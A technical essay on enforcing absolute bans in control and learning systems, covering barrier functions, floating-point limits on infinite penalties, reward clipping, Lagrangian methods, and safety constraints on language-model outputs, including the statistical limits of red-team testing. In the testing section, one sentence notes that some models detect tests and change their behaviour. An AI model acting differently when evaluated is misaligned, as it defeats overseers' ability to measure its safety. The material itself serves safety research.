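A car that moves continuously and can brake at a rate of 1 needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. If d is its distance from the wall, the function

h = 2d − v²

is positive exactly when the car has more room than it needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a function of this form as an example. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u), so the condition becomes

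u ≤ κ(2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

At speed 5 with 15 units left and κ = 1, the limit on u is −0.5. If the agent requests acceleration, the controller brakes at 0.5 instead, the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If the agent already brakes harder than that, the controller leaves its action unchanged. Ames and colleagues calculate such corrections by finding the permitted action closest to the one the agent requested, so the method works with any agent.

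The value of κ determines how much of the permitted space the car can use freely. At speed 5, the distances are as follows.

| κ | The car must start braking at | The car may accelerate fully beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 13.5 |
| Ban at the edge only | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With κ = 0.1, the car has to start braking at five times its stopping distance, while with κ = 10 it behaves almost as it would under a plain ban. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) proves a similar result for controllers with finite sets of states and actions. A lower rate never allows more actions, and it can shrink the set of states in which the controller works.

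The choice of h also matters. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the safe set of any valid barrier function lies inside the true set of safe states. The kernel is the largest such set, according to *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), but a designer who doesn't know the kernel has to use a smaller one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls finding a large safe set the main difficulty of the method.

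Distance to the wall, h = d, is not a valid choice for the car. Acceleration changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so a car close to the wall at high speed may have no action that satisfies the condition. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a fixed multiple of the car's own speed. A similar function for the wall is

h = d − 6v

which is valid at speeds up to 6. It is simple, but at speed 6 it requires 36 units when the car needs only 18 to stop. Among all combinations of a speed up to 6 and a distance up to 36, it excludes 40% of the kernel.

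Another way to construct h is to choose an emergency manoeuvre and set h to the closest distance the system would come to the forbidden region while performing it. For full braking, the car's closest distance to the wall is d − v²/2, and h describes the kernel exactly. Braking at half strength gives h = d − v², which makes the car keep twice the distance it needs. Ames and colleagues note that such functions sometimes have an exact formula, but otherwise become difficult to calculate as the number of variables grows.

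A safe set smaller than the kernel can leave room to recover from errors. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller satisfying the condition also drives the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set. Suppose a car using h = d − 6v is moving at speed 3 with only 10 units left, where h is −8. Full braking for 2 units of time brings it to speed 1 with 6 units left, and h is zero again. The car can recover because it never left the kernel. If the safe set were the whole kernel, a car pushed outside it could not avoid the wall.

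An older type of barrier function rises to infinity at the edge of the safe set, like an infinite cost. Ames and colleagues usually prefer a function h that stays finite there, because it is still defined outside the safe set. The controller can then measure how far the system has strayed and identify which actions would bring it back.

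## Infinities, zeros and very large numbers in computation

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format that limits both their range and their number of significant digits. The format includes plus and minus infinity, and NaN ("not a number") for results with no defined value. Rounding can turn a zero probability into a finite penalty, or the reverse. The table gives the limits of four common formats, based on figures from *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019).

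| Format | Largest number | Gap between numbers near 400 | Gap near 10⁸ | exp(−x) becomes zero for x above about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 65,500 | 0.25 | out of range | 17 |
| bfloat16 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 2 | 524,288 | 87 to 92 |
| Single precision | 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.00003 | 8 | 103 |
| Double precision | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 744 |

### Small constants in place of zero

Software for active inference commonly adds a small constant, such as 10⁻¹⁶, to a probability before taking its logarithm, to keep the result finite. The logarithm of 10⁻¹⁶ is −36.8, so an outcome given zero probability in the agent's preferences has a penalty of 36.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A 1% chance of the forbidden state then adds only about 0.37 nats to the expected penalty, which is why the agent in the earlier example took the short route when 10⁻¹⁶ replaced zero.

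The constant turns the designer's ban into a finite penalty of about 27 in units of reward, far below the penalty threshold of 390. The agent would keep taking the short route until its risk reached about 12%.

The agent would avoid a 1% risk only if the constant were below about 10⁻¹⁷⁶. Double precision can store a number that small, but single precision cannot. With the smallest positive single-precision number, about 10⁻⁴⁵, the penalty for a 1% risk is only about 1.

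Other software limits the logarithm itself. In its standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, the neural network library PyTorch replaces any logarithm below −100 with −100. Its documentation explains that an infinite term could be multiplied by zero and would also make the gradient infinite. Suppose a network gives a state zero probability of being unsafe, and the state turns out to be unsafe. The exact loss is infinite, but PyTorch computes it as 100. In an average over 1,000 examples, this mistake adds only 0.1 to the loss.

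### When an infinity becomes NaN

The convention that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an average fails in floating-point arithmetic, where zero times infinity is NaN. With an infinite cost, a program that adds up every possible outcome of the two routes gets

short: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

long: 1 × 6 + 0 × (−∞) = NaN

Only the perfectly safe route has an unusable value, NaN. Testing whether NaN is greater or less than any number returns false. A program that keeps the first route unless a later one has a greater value will therefore take whichever route the programmer listed first.

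The error spreads quickly in planning. A planner often multiplies a table of transition probabilities by a list of state values, and the table has a zero for every impossible transition. If one forbidden state has a value of minus infinity, every action that cannot lead there directly gets NaN on the first pass. If the maximum over actions propagates those NaNs, every action gets NaN on the second pass, because zero times NaN is also NaN.

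Infinity minus infinity is NaN too, which affects the learning rule

V ← V + η(r − V)

After an accident with infinite cost, V is minus infinity. On the next safe trip, r − V is plus infinity, so the update V + η(r − V) gives NaN. Writing the update as (1 − η)V + ηr, which is equivalent for finite numbers, avoids the NaN for any η below 1 and keeps V at minus infinity.

### When every action is masked

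When the car was at speed 3 with two cells to go, a rule that banned only the last step before a crash left it with no permitted action. If the mask sets the scores of all three actions to minus infinity, their exponentials are all zero, and softmax divides zero by zero. In a small table of scores in PyTorch's *Safe Softmax*, the column with no permitted entries gets three NaNs, while the other columns get ordinary probabilities.

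If the mask uses −10⁸ instead, all three actions have the same score, so the car chooses among them at random and accelerates towards the wall a third of the time. Some programs add −10⁸ to the original scores rather than replacing them. In double precision, the agent then chooses among the banned actions according to its original preferences. In single precision, scores of 2, −2 and 0 all round to −10⁸, so the choice is random again. Half precision cannot store −10⁸, so converting it gives minus infinity, which produces NaNs again.

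A NaN at least shows that something is wrong, but it can damage far more than one decision. In *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values*, a discussion on PyTorch's user forum, a programmer had masked an entire row of a calculation and left it out of the loss, so it should have contributed nothing to training. But the software multiplied the row's NaNs by zero and got more NaNs, which filled the whole gradient for one of the inputs. A single state without permitted actions could likewise spoil an update based on thousands of states. One workaround suggested on the forum is to use finite numbers in the mask, but a large negative number then hides the fact that no action was permitted.

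If at least one action is permitted, −10⁸ and minus infinity give the same result in practice, because exp(−10⁸) rounds to zero in every format in the table. They still differ mathematically. The *BugZoo* of TorchLean, software for proving properties of neural networks, includes a proof that a score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, but the proof does not cover finite substitutes. *BugZoo* also warns that accuracy tests may not reveal a reversed mask, which blocks the permitted entries and allows the banned ones.

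### What a large penalty does to a value network

With a penalty of 10⁸, a single-precision program loses small differences in reward. Suppose a car can no longer avoid a wall but can still earn a reward of 1, 2 or 3 before it crashes. Without discounting, the three choices are worth −99,999,999, −99,999,998 and −99,999,997, which all round to −100,000,000. With a penalty of 400, their values would stay distinct. A finite penalty lets an agent rank its choices outside the viability kernel, where a crash is unavoidable, but a penalty this large removes part of that ranking. An agent that discounts the future can still tell an early crash from a late one.

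Large penalties more often cause problems in training. A value network usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target. If the estimate is 10 and the agent incurs a penalty of 400, the error is 410 and the loss is 168,100. The gradient is 410 times as large as for an error of 1. With a penalty of 10⁸, it is about 100 million times as large, so one accident can overwrite what the network learned from many ordinary trips. In half precision, squaring any error above about 256 gives infinity.

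The lower layers of a network are even more sensitive to the scale of the targets. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016) show that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to these layers, because each update is proportional to the error multiplied by the weights of the top layer, and both grow with the targets.

In one experiment, a small network learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most targets were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. Standard training needed a small step size to avoid being disrupted by the large target, and the network then barely improved on the others. This resembles an agent that receives a huge penalty once in 1,000 trips.

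Their remedy, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on

(target − μ)/σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, the algorithm also adjusts the network's last layer so that its existing predictions stay the same. Without this adjustment, one large target would change every other prediction. The rescaled targets are bounded, and stay between −100 and 100 if each new target has a weight of 10⁻⁴ in the running averages.

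Pop-Art limits the size of the updates, but it also shrinks ordinary differences. For the short route with a penalty of 10⁸, the standard deviation is about 10 million. The difference between rewards of 10 and 6 then becomes 0.0000004, which a network can hardly learn.

An optimisation problem is ill-conditioned if the objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a program uses gradient descent to minimise

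(y − 1)² + Cx²

where the second term is a penalty for moving x away from zero. If the step size is above 1/C, x overshoots by more each time and the method diverges. With a step size of 1/(2C), x reaches zero in one step, but the error in y shrinks by only 1/C of its size per step. Reducing that error tenfold takes about 920 steps when C is 400 and about 230 million when C is 10⁸.

### Clipping rewards

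Early deep Q-learning avoided large targets by changing the rewards. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the same agent design on seven video games with very different scoring. During training, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This limited the size of the gradients and let them use one learning rate for all the games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later versions clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

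Clipping also reduces any penalty above 1, even an infinite one, to 1. At the fork between the two routes, the result depends on how the agent receives its reward. If each arrival brings a single payment, clipping turns both 10 and 6 into 1, and the routes are worth

short: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

long: 1

The agent takes the long route, but only because it no longer knows that the short one has a higher reward. If it instead receives ten separate payments of 1 on the short route and six on the long one, clipping changes only the penalty:

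short: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.89

long: 6

The agent now takes the short route, and would do so at any risk up to 36%. Raising the penalty has no effect, because the program clips it before the agent learns from it.

Removing reward clipping can change an agent's behaviour a lot. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns far more than eating a pellet, but van Hasselt and colleagues' clipped agent valued them equally. With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The typical gradient size varied between games by a factor of less than 100 with Pop-Art, almost 10,000 with clipping, and more than a million with neither.

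*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that another method, from Pohlen and colleagues (2018), later became the most common one for unclipped Atari rewards. It compresses the values instead of the rewards, so a larger penalty still gives a lower value. But compression can change the penalty threshold when results are random. Suppose a network learns the average of

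√(|x| + 1) − 1

with the sign of x restored. Rewards of 10 and 6 become 2.32 and 1.65, and a penalty of 400 becomes 19. The agent now prefers the long route only if the penalty exceeds about 4,300, compared with 390 before compression.

### Exponentiated values

In KL control, a program can store an infinite cost exactly, because the desirability z = exp(−v) of a forbidden state is zero. In single precision, however, the desirability of any state with a cost above about 103 also rounds to zero, so a penalty of 400 has the same effect as an infinite cost.

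Ordinary costs can add up to the same limit. If each step costs 1 and the goal is 110 steps away, the agent's current state and all its neighbours have zero desirability, just like forbidden states. The rule for choosing the next state divides each p₀ × z by the sum of these products, so here it divides zero by zero.

A temperature can extend the range. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses

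z = exp(−v/α)

where α is the temperature. The paper uses this form because the updates need only addition and multiplication, which are easier than a minimum to calculate on encrypted data. At α = 10, the limit rises from about 103 to 1,030. But the temperature also multiplies the cost of departing from the uncontrolled dynamics, so raising it makes the agent steer less.

Rescaling is another option when only the ratios between desirabilities matter. In the average-cost version in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017), adding the same number to every v gives another valid solution. A program can therefore multiply every z by the same factor and use very large numbers as well as very small ones. In single precision, this allows costs to differ by up to about 192 before the desirabilities of the highest-cost states round to zero.

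### Flags and logarithms

Storing a ban separately, as a yes-or-no flag, is the simplest way to avoid confusing it with a number. Learned safety functions already do this when they label actions safe or unsafe. PyTorch's masked tensors pair each number with a true-or-false entry, and a fully masked column produces blanks instead of NaNs. According to PyTorch's *torch.masked* (2022), this feature was still a prototype in April 2026. The designer still needs a fallback, such as full braking, for states with no permitted action.

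For exponentiated values, a program can work with logarithms throughout. To add exponentials without losing the small ones, it first takes out the largest exponent a:

log Σ exp(xᵢ) = a + log Σ exp(xᵢ − a)

With exponents of −1,000 and −1,002, both exponentials round to zero even in double precision, so the direct calculation gives minus infinity. The formula above gives −1,000 + log(1 + exp(−2)), or −999.87. Blanchard and colleagues show that the shift prevents overflow, makes any remaining underflow harmless, and is about as accurate as the direct formula when neither problem occurs. But if every exponent is minus infinity, a is too, and the subtraction gives NaN, so the program has to check for that case.

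*Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) uses the same shift when choosing the size of a penalty, because its method adds up exponentials of penalties and costs that could overflow if calculated directly. The method also calculates the highest success rate that an infinite penalty could achieve, so the designer can tell when a larger penalty would not be enough.

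### The smallest sufficient penalty

Any penalty above the threshold is safe in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn in *Safe Value Functions* that a very large one can lead to poor exploration or an ill-conditioned problem in practice. They therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. At the fork between the two routes, this is a reason to choose 400 rather than 10⁸. But a penalty just above an estimated threshold may be too small if the estimate is too low.

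In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues note that a designer can also lower the required penalty, and improve conditioning, by penalizing unviable states earlier. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty of 149 is sufficient if failure can take eight steps. If the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it leaves the viability kernel, 2.5 is enough. Penalizing earlier requires the designer to know where the kernel ends, or at least to recognise some unviable states before failure.

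### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier λ with a squared penalty of moderate size ρ. Let g measure how far the agent exceeds a limit, with a negative value if it is within the limit. The agent maximises

reward − max(0, λ + ρg)²/(2ρ)

and the method then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρg)

In the earlier example, the reward is x, and x must not exceed zero. A squared penalty alone always leaves a small violation. With λ = 0 and ρ = 10, the augmented method also starts with a violation, x = 0.1. The update then raises λ to 1, and the agent chooses x = 0 exactly, so the penalty size ρ never has to grow. *CSPO* points out that the penalty starts before the agent reaches the limit, once g exceeds −λ/ρ. With λ = 1 and ρ = 10, it starts at x = −0.1.

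The squared term also helps with a non-zero risk budget. An ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of 0.5% kept switching between the routes at the fork. With ρ = 100,000 and λ = 0, the augmented method first takes the short route 89% of the time. The update raises λ to 390, and the agent then takes the short route exactly half the time, which meets the budget.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the final policy from such a method comes close to the best permitted one. Guarantees for ordinary Lagrangian methods typically apply only to a random mixture of all the policies from training, and a single policy drawn from that mixture may break the limit badly. In a constrained version of the cliff test, the augmented method settled smoothly while the ordinary one oscillated. On larger simulated control tasks,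 the augmented method performed about as well as strong existing methods.

The proof allows a small violation, so it does not guarantee a strict ban. Halving the permitted violation multiplies the bound on the number of gradient calculations by 64. The choice of ρ still matters, because too large a value makes the problem ill-conditioned again, while a value near zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

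In deep reinforcement learning, ρ controls both the penalty and the growth of the multiplier. *CSPO* warns that this can make the multiplier grow too fast and the policy oscillate, so ρ often needs careful tuning for each task. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) shows that the squared term improves conditioning only near the limit and only where the penalty is active.

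A single multiplier applies the same weight in every state, which can make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. Such networks are hard to train with ordinary updates. The multiplier lags behind changes in the policy, so it is too low while the agent is unsafe and too high once the agent is safe. The network also spreads high multipliers to safe states near a hazard, and can lose the multipliers it learned for dangerous states that the agent no longer visits.

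One method adds a squared penalty, which takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, and trains a network to match a calculated target for each multiplier. In its developers' experiments, the method was safer, earned more reward and trained more stably than leading alternatives.

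## Forbidden outputs in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A forbidden state is a text the designer never wants to appear, such as instructions for making a weapon.

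When a language model writes an answer, adding a given token always produces the same longer text, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens. The model is therefore in the same position as an agent in KL control. Exact conditioning favoured the dangerous route at the fork, where some of the randomness was outside the agent's control, but it is harmless here. The exception is a longer exchange, where a user's reply or the result of a web search is outside the model's control.

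### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that training on the score alone can produce garbled or repetitive text. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With p for the trained model's distribution over texts and p₀ for the original's, training maximises

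average reward − α × D(p‖p₀)

where α acts as a temperature. The best possible distribution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp( r(x)/α ) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this amounts to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and exp(reward/α) as the evidence.

If forbidden texts have a reward of minus infinity and all others have equal rewards, the optimum is the original distribution conditioned on the text being allowed. As with a reference policy, a text that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

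A finite penalty does not reduce the probability of a forbidden answer to zero. The table shows the remaining probability for two prompts, one that rarely gets a forbidden answer from the original model and one that almost always does.

| Penalty divided by α | Original probability 0.01 | Original probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.000068 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0045 |
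| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the same penalty leaves a forbidden answer almost 10,000 times as probable on the second prompt as on the first. A penalty that looks large enough for ordinary requests may therefore be too small for a prompt written to draw out a forbidden answer.

As in KL control, giving a text infinite cost adds only a finite amount to the divergence, 4.6 nats even if the text originally had a probability of 99%. The KL penalty would therefore allow a complete ban, but it is difficult to reach one by training.

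### Why training stops short of zero

A language model uses softmax to turn token scores into probabilities, and softmax gives zero only for a score of minus infinity. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that a softmax model therefore gives every string of tokens some probability, including strings that could never occur in its training data. A token needs a score about 21 below the highest score to have a probability of one in a billion.

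Training also slows down as a bad text becomes less likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that training directly lowers a bad text's probability only when the model produces that text. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, when the model learns to avoid similar texts or shifts probability to other texts.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a forbidden text has probability p and penalty C, a single score controls p, and there is no KL penalty. The average policy gradient update with step size η lowers the score by

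η × C × p(1 − p)

When p is small, each update therefore raises 1/p by about ηC. If ηC is 1, p takes about 900 updates to fall from 1% to 0.1%, about a million to reach one in a million, and another million to halve again. A penalty ten times as large makes p fall ten times faster, but p never reaches zero.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small experiment. They trained the language model DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of bad words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

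Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward texts, then directly lowers the main model's probability of writing them. In the small experiment, the probability of bad words kept falling to a much lower level, with almost no change in average reward. In tests with models of 135 million and one billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad answers, although it updated the main model half as often.

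The second model has to find as many kinds of bad text as possible, so Zhao and colleagues train it with the divergence whose first argument is the target distribution. This divergence penalises the model heavily for missing any kind. If the first model seldom writes bad text, the second may have little to learn from. A capable second model could also do harm if someone stole it.

In their first larger test, α was 0.2 and most rewards lay between −5 and 5. The exact optimum would cut the odds of an answer at the bottom of that range, relative to one at the top, by a factor of exp(50) (about 5 × 10²¹). Bad answers nevertheless remained common enough to compare methods by counting them. The penalty in that test was large enough in theory, but training had not reached the optimum.

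If a program always picks the most probable token, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature zero, every text but one has a probability of exactly zero. The remaining text may still be forbidden. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero for one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, on the paper's first set of test prompts. Failures became more common as the temperature rose.

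### Token masks and conditioning

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and enforce the ban as it generates text. The simplest way is a token mask, which at each step removes any token that would make an allowed text impossible to complete. As with masks in games, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

This guarantees an allowed text, but it can change which allowed texts are likely. Suppose an answer begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that only 1% of A's continuations are allowed, while all of B's are.

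| | Begins with A | Begins with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% |
| Continuations that are allowed | 1% | 100% |
| With a token mask | 90% | 10% |
| Conditioned on an allowed text | 8.3% | 91.7% |

The mask permits A because at least one allowed continuation exists. It then forces the model into continuations that it would have chosen only once in 100 times. Conditioning takes account of how many continuations are allowed:

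A: 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.083

If A is the opening of a helpful reply to a dangerous request and B is the opening of a refusal, the masked model starts to help and then avoids the forbidden details, while the conditioned model refuses most of the time. Both methods give the forbidden texts zero probability, but conditioning also makes the model less likely to produce openings that usually lead to them.

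The general rule uses h(u), the probability that the original model, continuing from the text u, will finish with an allowed text. The conditioned probability of the next token a is

p₀(a | u) × h(ua) / h(u)

This is the same rule as in KL control, with h in place of the desirability z. A mask in effect replaces h(ua) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Conditioning also changes the original model as little as a complete ban allows. In the example, the conditioned model's divergence from the original is −log 0.109, or 2.2, compared with 4.1 for the mask.

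*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) explains why programs use masks anyway. Calculating h exactly would require summing the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is usually impossible, but checking whether a grammar still allows the text can be fast enough to do at every token.

To correct this, they generate several texts with a mask and weight each text by the product of the shares of probability that the mask left at each step. In the example, 900 of 1,000 masked texts would begin with A, with a weight of 0.01 each, and 100 would begin with B, with a weight of 1 each. The weighted share of A is 9/109, which is the correct 8.3%. Their full method applies the weights while the texts are being generated, so it can drop unpromising texts early and copy promising ones.

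On a test of turning questions into SQL, a database language, the model's accuracy was 53.1% without a mask, 55.9% with one and 59.7% after the weights corrected the distortion. The correction made no significant difference on another test, which involved working out an agent's goal.

Another way to condition exactly is rejection sampling, which generates a whole text, discards it if it is forbidden, and starts again. This takes about nine drafts on average in the example, but it can take thousands when allowed texts are rare.

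Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) reduce the waste with CARS, the algorithm in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. CARS records every opening it finds impossible to complete and subtracts that opening's probability from later drafts. It also records the other banned tokens it could have chosen along the way. In one of the paper's illustrations, a single failed draft removes 63% of the original probability, while an older method that records only the failure removes 9%.

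On the same SQL test set that Loula and colleagues used, CARS answered 57.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for a mask, and needed 1.11 drafts per question. In a test of writing XML, it produced 100 valid files in 440 drafts, while plain rejection sampling produced fewer than 100 in 2,000 drafts.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a related method for what they called grammar-aligned decoding. It also uses earlier drafts to estimate how much probability leads to invalid texts, but it generates each draft with a mask. According to Parys and colleagues, its results approach the correct distribution only in the long run, which may take thousands of samples.

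Masking sometimes works better than conditioning. Vieira and colleagues used both to remove token strings that should never occur, and measured how well the resulting models predicted real text. Conditioning was better for all six models on one collection of text, but masking was better for five of the six on another. The original models gave the banned strings little probability, so conditioning had little distortion to correct.

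These experiments mostly concern grammar, where a program can detect errors early. Dangerous content may become recognisable only after several sentences. If CARS can check only finished texts, it stays exact but loses much of its speed.

A mask also has to cover every token string that produces the banned text. There can be many, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for the phrase "Hello, world". If the mask bans only the usual token for a word, the model can still spell the word from smaller tokens.

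A mask that bans too much can give an allowed text zero probability, which *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) calls a "false zero". The program that proposes texts will then never produce that text, however many samples it draws. If the mask is too loose, a check on the finished text can still reject a text that the mask should have banned.

### Almost-sure safety during generation

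Rejection sampling ensures that the released text is allowed almost surely, meaning with probability one, provided that the program never releases an unchecked answer. The program also needs a fallback, such as a standard refusal, for when it runs out of drafts.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* applies the budget method of Sauté RL to text to seek the same guarantee without discarding whole answers one by one. The guarantee requires a sufficiently large penalty and an exact solution of the resulting decision problem, and it holds only relative to the cost model that scores the text.

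In practice, a program can compare only a limited number of candidate answers. If half of all answers to a prompt are forbidden and the program draws ten independently, all ten will be forbidden about once in 1,000 tries. The program then releases a forbidden answer unless it has a fallback. No penalty can prevent this, because a penalty only affects how the existing candidates rank.

The cost model is the other weak point. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are forbidden and the cost model misses one in 100 of those. Rejection sampling then releases a forbidden answer about 0.11% of the time, even though the cost model classified every released answer as safe. The rate could be higher if the program also searches for the answer with the highest reward, since a user who asks for something forbidden may well rate a forbidden answer highly.

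### What clean tests can establish

Testing cannot show that a probability is zero. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

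| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 520 | 0.58% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that fails once in a million answers would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

Three million trials without a forbidden output are good evidence against a rate of one in a million, because that result is 20 times as likely if the rate is zero as if it is one in a million. But the result is only 1.003 times as likely under a rate of zero as under a rate of one in a billion. However many trials a developer runs, some rates above zero will fit the results almost as well as zero does.

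In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that clean tests are still useful for common failures. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, calculates how many clean trials would shift the odds from a given failure rate toward half that rate. A tenfold shift takes 458 trials for a rate of 1% and, by the same formula, about 4.6 million for a rate of one in a million.

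Better tests can reduce these numbers. Suppose testers can provoke a failure 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, which Kaur equates to about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. The success rates must differ between safe and unsafe models, because testers who succeed 90% of the time against both learn nothing from a failed attempt. The figures also depend on the trials being independent and the model behaving in tests as it does in use, but some models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

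A search can show that a language model gives harmful text a nonzero probability, even when sampling would miss that text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible answers to one prompt, starting with the branches most likely to lead to a harmful text. They add up the exact probabilities of the harmful texts they find. The true probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least this total, even if the search misses most harmful texts.

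In one experiment with the model Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave only an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of one. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a proven lower limit of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. It would take more than two million samples on average to see one answer that rare. The checker only looked for listed words, so some of the texts it flagged may have been harmless. When the search finds nothing, its lower limit is zero, but the true probability may still be higher.

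Testing a model and a checker separately can take fewer trials than testing them together, but the forbidden texts used to test the checker have to resemble the ones the model would write. Suppose the model produces no forbidden text in 30,000 answers and the checker catches all of 300 forbidden texts. The upper limits on their failure rates are then one in 10,000 for the model and 1% for the checker. Multiplying them gives a limit of one in a million for forbidden text that gets past the checker, from about 30,000 tests. But if one in 10,000 of the model's answers is forbidden, collecting 300 forbidden texts from it takes about three million answers. A model trained to produce bad texts, like the second one in RePULSe, could supply them much sooner, but its texts might be easier or harder for the checker to recognise.

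### Hard rules in published specifications

Some developers publish rules they describe as absolute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave and includes a section of "red-line principles". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and that users and developers can override only the defaults. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions.

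That order works like a lexicographic ordering. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, however strongly a user argues for the other. The safety rule therefore overrides a request for help making a bomb, while a user's request for an insulting joke about themselves generally overrides the default against abuse. The ordering settles conflicts between instructions, but it does not determine what chance of contributing to harm a model may accept, which is the difficulty absolute prohibitions face under risk.

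OpenAI says it does not let the model weigh each case because a model that obeyed only the instructions it judged good for society would leave the company settling moral questions for everyone. OpenAI also keeps the list of hard rules short, because each rule could limit intellectual freedom.

However, the document describes the behaviour the company wants, not how training produces it. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that its models do not fully follow it. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere.

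A model can have a low probability of breaking a rule even if the rule is absolute in the specification. If developers teach the rule through rewards, even an unlimited penalty in the specification becomes a finite change in the network's scores. A mask or filter outside the model can reduce the probability to exactly zero, but only for texts that it recognises. This makes it easy to enforce a ban on a list of words, but not a ban on helping with catastrophic harm, because no list contains every text that could help.
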